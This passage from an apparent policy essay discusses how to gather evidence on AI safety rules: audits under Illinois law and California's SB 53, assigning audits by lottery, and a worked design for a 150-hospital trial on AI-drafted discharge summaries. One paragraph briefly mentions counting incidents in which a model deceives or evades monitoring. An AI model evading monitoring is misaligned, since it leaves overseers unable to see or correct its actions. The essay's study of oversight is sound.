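Near misses are a good proxy for catastrophes only if they share the same causes and the transparency rule does not change the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe. The rule also must not create another route to catastrophe, for example by revealing a weakness that attackers can use. Finally, the chance of detecting a near miss must be the same with and without the rule. The first three requirements need an argument about how catastrophes would happen, because data on near misses alone cannot establish them.

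Studies could reasonably count the deception incidents covered by the state laws, since a model that evades monitoring could later do something worse that nobody stops. But a developer with better monitoring will find more of these incidents. An outside team could avoid this problem by running the same detection software on random samples of every developer's activity logs. The team would still have to check that the software detects deception equally well in different models.

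### Letting chance decide who is audited

Illinois will require audits of all large developers from 1 January 2028, except that developers that become large later will have 90 days to comply. Researchers will therefore have almost no unaudited large developers to compare with the audited ones.

A state could instead draw lots to decide the order of the first audits. There may be too few good auditors for everyone at first, and a lottery would be a fair way to decide who waits. An earlier version of SB 53 delayed its audit requirement until 2030 to give a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. With so few developers, a comparison of those audited earlier and later still could not detect a modest effect on failures.

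Illinois could learn more about whether its audits are accurate. Developers will choose and pay their own auditors, as plants in Gujarat did before its reform. The act bars developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other and bans payments that depend on the audit's result. But a developer unhappy with an audit can still hire a different auditor the following year.

The state could ask a second team to repeat a random fifth of the audits without warning. It could also tell a random half of the auditors to expect more rechecks, then see whether their reports become more accurate. Accuracy is easier to study than failures because every audit contains many findings to recheck, although findings from the same auditor are not independent.

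Another study could assign auditors to clients by lottery. Suppose one auditor typically finds six problems and another finds two. If the stricter auditor's clients later have fewer failures, strict audits probably help. But the stricter auditor may also give better advice, and this design can't separate the two effects.

Auditors in Illinois check whether a developer has complied with the law, including by following its own risk plan, so a developer with a weak plan could pass every year. None of these study designs would make that kind of audit a good test of safety. A state that wants audits to test safety should also change what auditors examine.

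All of these studies would work better with more organisations. Thousands of hospitals, employers and public agencies *deploy* AI, and how often it fails depends partly on how they set it up and check its output. An evaluator can audit some of them and leave others for later, even if they all use the same model. Congress also seems less likely to block state rules for deployers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would preserve those rules, along with state rules for what state governments buy.

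### A trial in 150 hospitals

A state could test whether outside audits reduce one kind of AI failure, errors in hospital discharge summaries. A doctor signs this summary when a patient leaves hospital, and it records what happened and which drugs the next doctor should continue. Suppose AI drafts most of these summaries at 150 hospitals in the state. A wrong dose or a missing allergy can cause serious harm.

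1. **Baseline.** For three months, reviewers measure how often discharge summaries at each hospital contain a serious error.
2. **Lottery.** The state pairs hospitals with similar error rates and draws lots within each pair. One hospital has audits in the first year, and the other has them in the second. Hospitals with the same management enter the lottery as a single unit.
3. **Audits.** An auditor arrives unannounced twice during the year. The state chooses the auditor by lot and pays a fixed fee. The auditor examines recent AI drafts and how doctors check them.
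4. **Response.** The hospital and the state health department receive the report within 30 days. The hospital has another 60 days to say what it will change, and the department can suspend its use of the software if the faults are dangerous.
5. **Outcome.** At the end of the first year, reviewers compare 400 randomly chosen summaries from each hospital with the patients' medical records. They count the summaries with a serious error and do not know which hospitals had audits.

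The reviewers' count is the outcome because hospitals' own incident reports would probably rise after an audit, even if the summaries improved. The sample should cover all discharged patients, including those whose summaries doctors wrote without AI. Otherwise, a hospital could lower its error rate by not using the software for its most complicated patients, much as some surgeons refused the sickest patients.

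Hospitals differ from each other, so the trial needs more errors than the Poisson formula suggests. A standard formula for the number of hospitals in each group is

1 + 7.85 × [(λ₀ + λ₁) / n + k² × (λ₀² + λ₁²)] / (λ₀ − λ₁)²

Here λ₀ and λ₁ are the error rates without and with audits, n is the number of summaries per hospital, and k measures how much hospitals' true error rates vary relative to their average. If audits cut the error rate from 2% to 1.6%, n is 400 and k is 0.3, the study would need about 74 hospitals per group.

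With 75 hospitals in each group, reviewers would expect to find about 600 errors in the comparison group. If hospitals were identical, 350 would be enough. Pairing similar hospitals should make the trial somewhat more powerful.

Reading 60,000 summaries at 15 minutes each would take 15,000 hours, or about a year for eight full-time reviewers. That is expensive for a research project, but less so for a state about to impose audits on every hospital.

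The main threat to the trial is that an audit at one hospital may reveal a software fault that the company then repairs everywhere, which would improve the comparison hospitals too. Nobody should ask a company to leave a dangerous fault in place for a study, so the trial would measure how much audits improve each hospital's own settings and checks but miss some of the benefit of software repairs. Researchers should record these repairs so that readers can judge how much the estimate leaves out.

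A second lottery could decide which audited hospitals have their reports published. This would help separate the effect of public disclosure from that of confidential audits. But with about 37 hospitals in each of these smaller groups, the trial could reliably detect only a further reduction of about 30% or more.

The researchers should publish their analysis plan before the lottery and analyze every hospital in its assigned group, even if an auditor never visited. They should also say in advance how they will interpret a disappointing result. If the error rate were 10% lower in the hospitals assigned to audits, the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of roughly 24% to a rise of 4%. The state could then conclude that audits had not halved the error rate, but it could not conclude that they had no effect.

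### Should governments wait for such evidence?

A trial like this would take at least two years, and longer if it covered developers. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that governments should not wait. They worry that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study, and point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In their view, early AI rules should aim to produce evidence, for example by making developers document and report what they do.

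Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, are more sympathetic to the idea that evidence should guide policy. But they too want policy to produce evidence, for instance by monitoring harm after a model's release and protecting outside researchers who test it, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. It is harder to decide what a government should do while the evidence is missing.

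Legislators would wait forever for a measurement of a rule's effect on catastrophes, so the lack of one is not a good reason to reject a rule. Nor does it justify adopting one, since the same reasoning would support any rule that someone claims will prevent a disaster. Legislators have to rely on weaker evidence, such as results from other industries, tests of near misses and the rule's cost. A cheap reporting duty needs less evidence than an expensive audit, but even a cheap rule does harm if it makes people think someone has dealt with the risk.

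Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* describes SB 53 as a way to start with transparency and build the evidence for later regulation. The law has serious gaps as a source of that evidence. It will give the public anonymised totals of very rare events, without the number of uses or a comparison group. The state will hold more detailed reports, but researchers could study them only if the state gave them access under strict confidentiality. Even then, they could not compare failure rates without data on use.

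Legislators can act early and still learn from the results, but only if they plan for both. They could collect data on use for a year before a new duty begins, then apply the duty to organisations in random order. A legislator may reasonably object that this leaves some people unprotected for longer. This objection is weaker when there are too few auditors to start everywhere at once, because some organisations will have to wait anyway.
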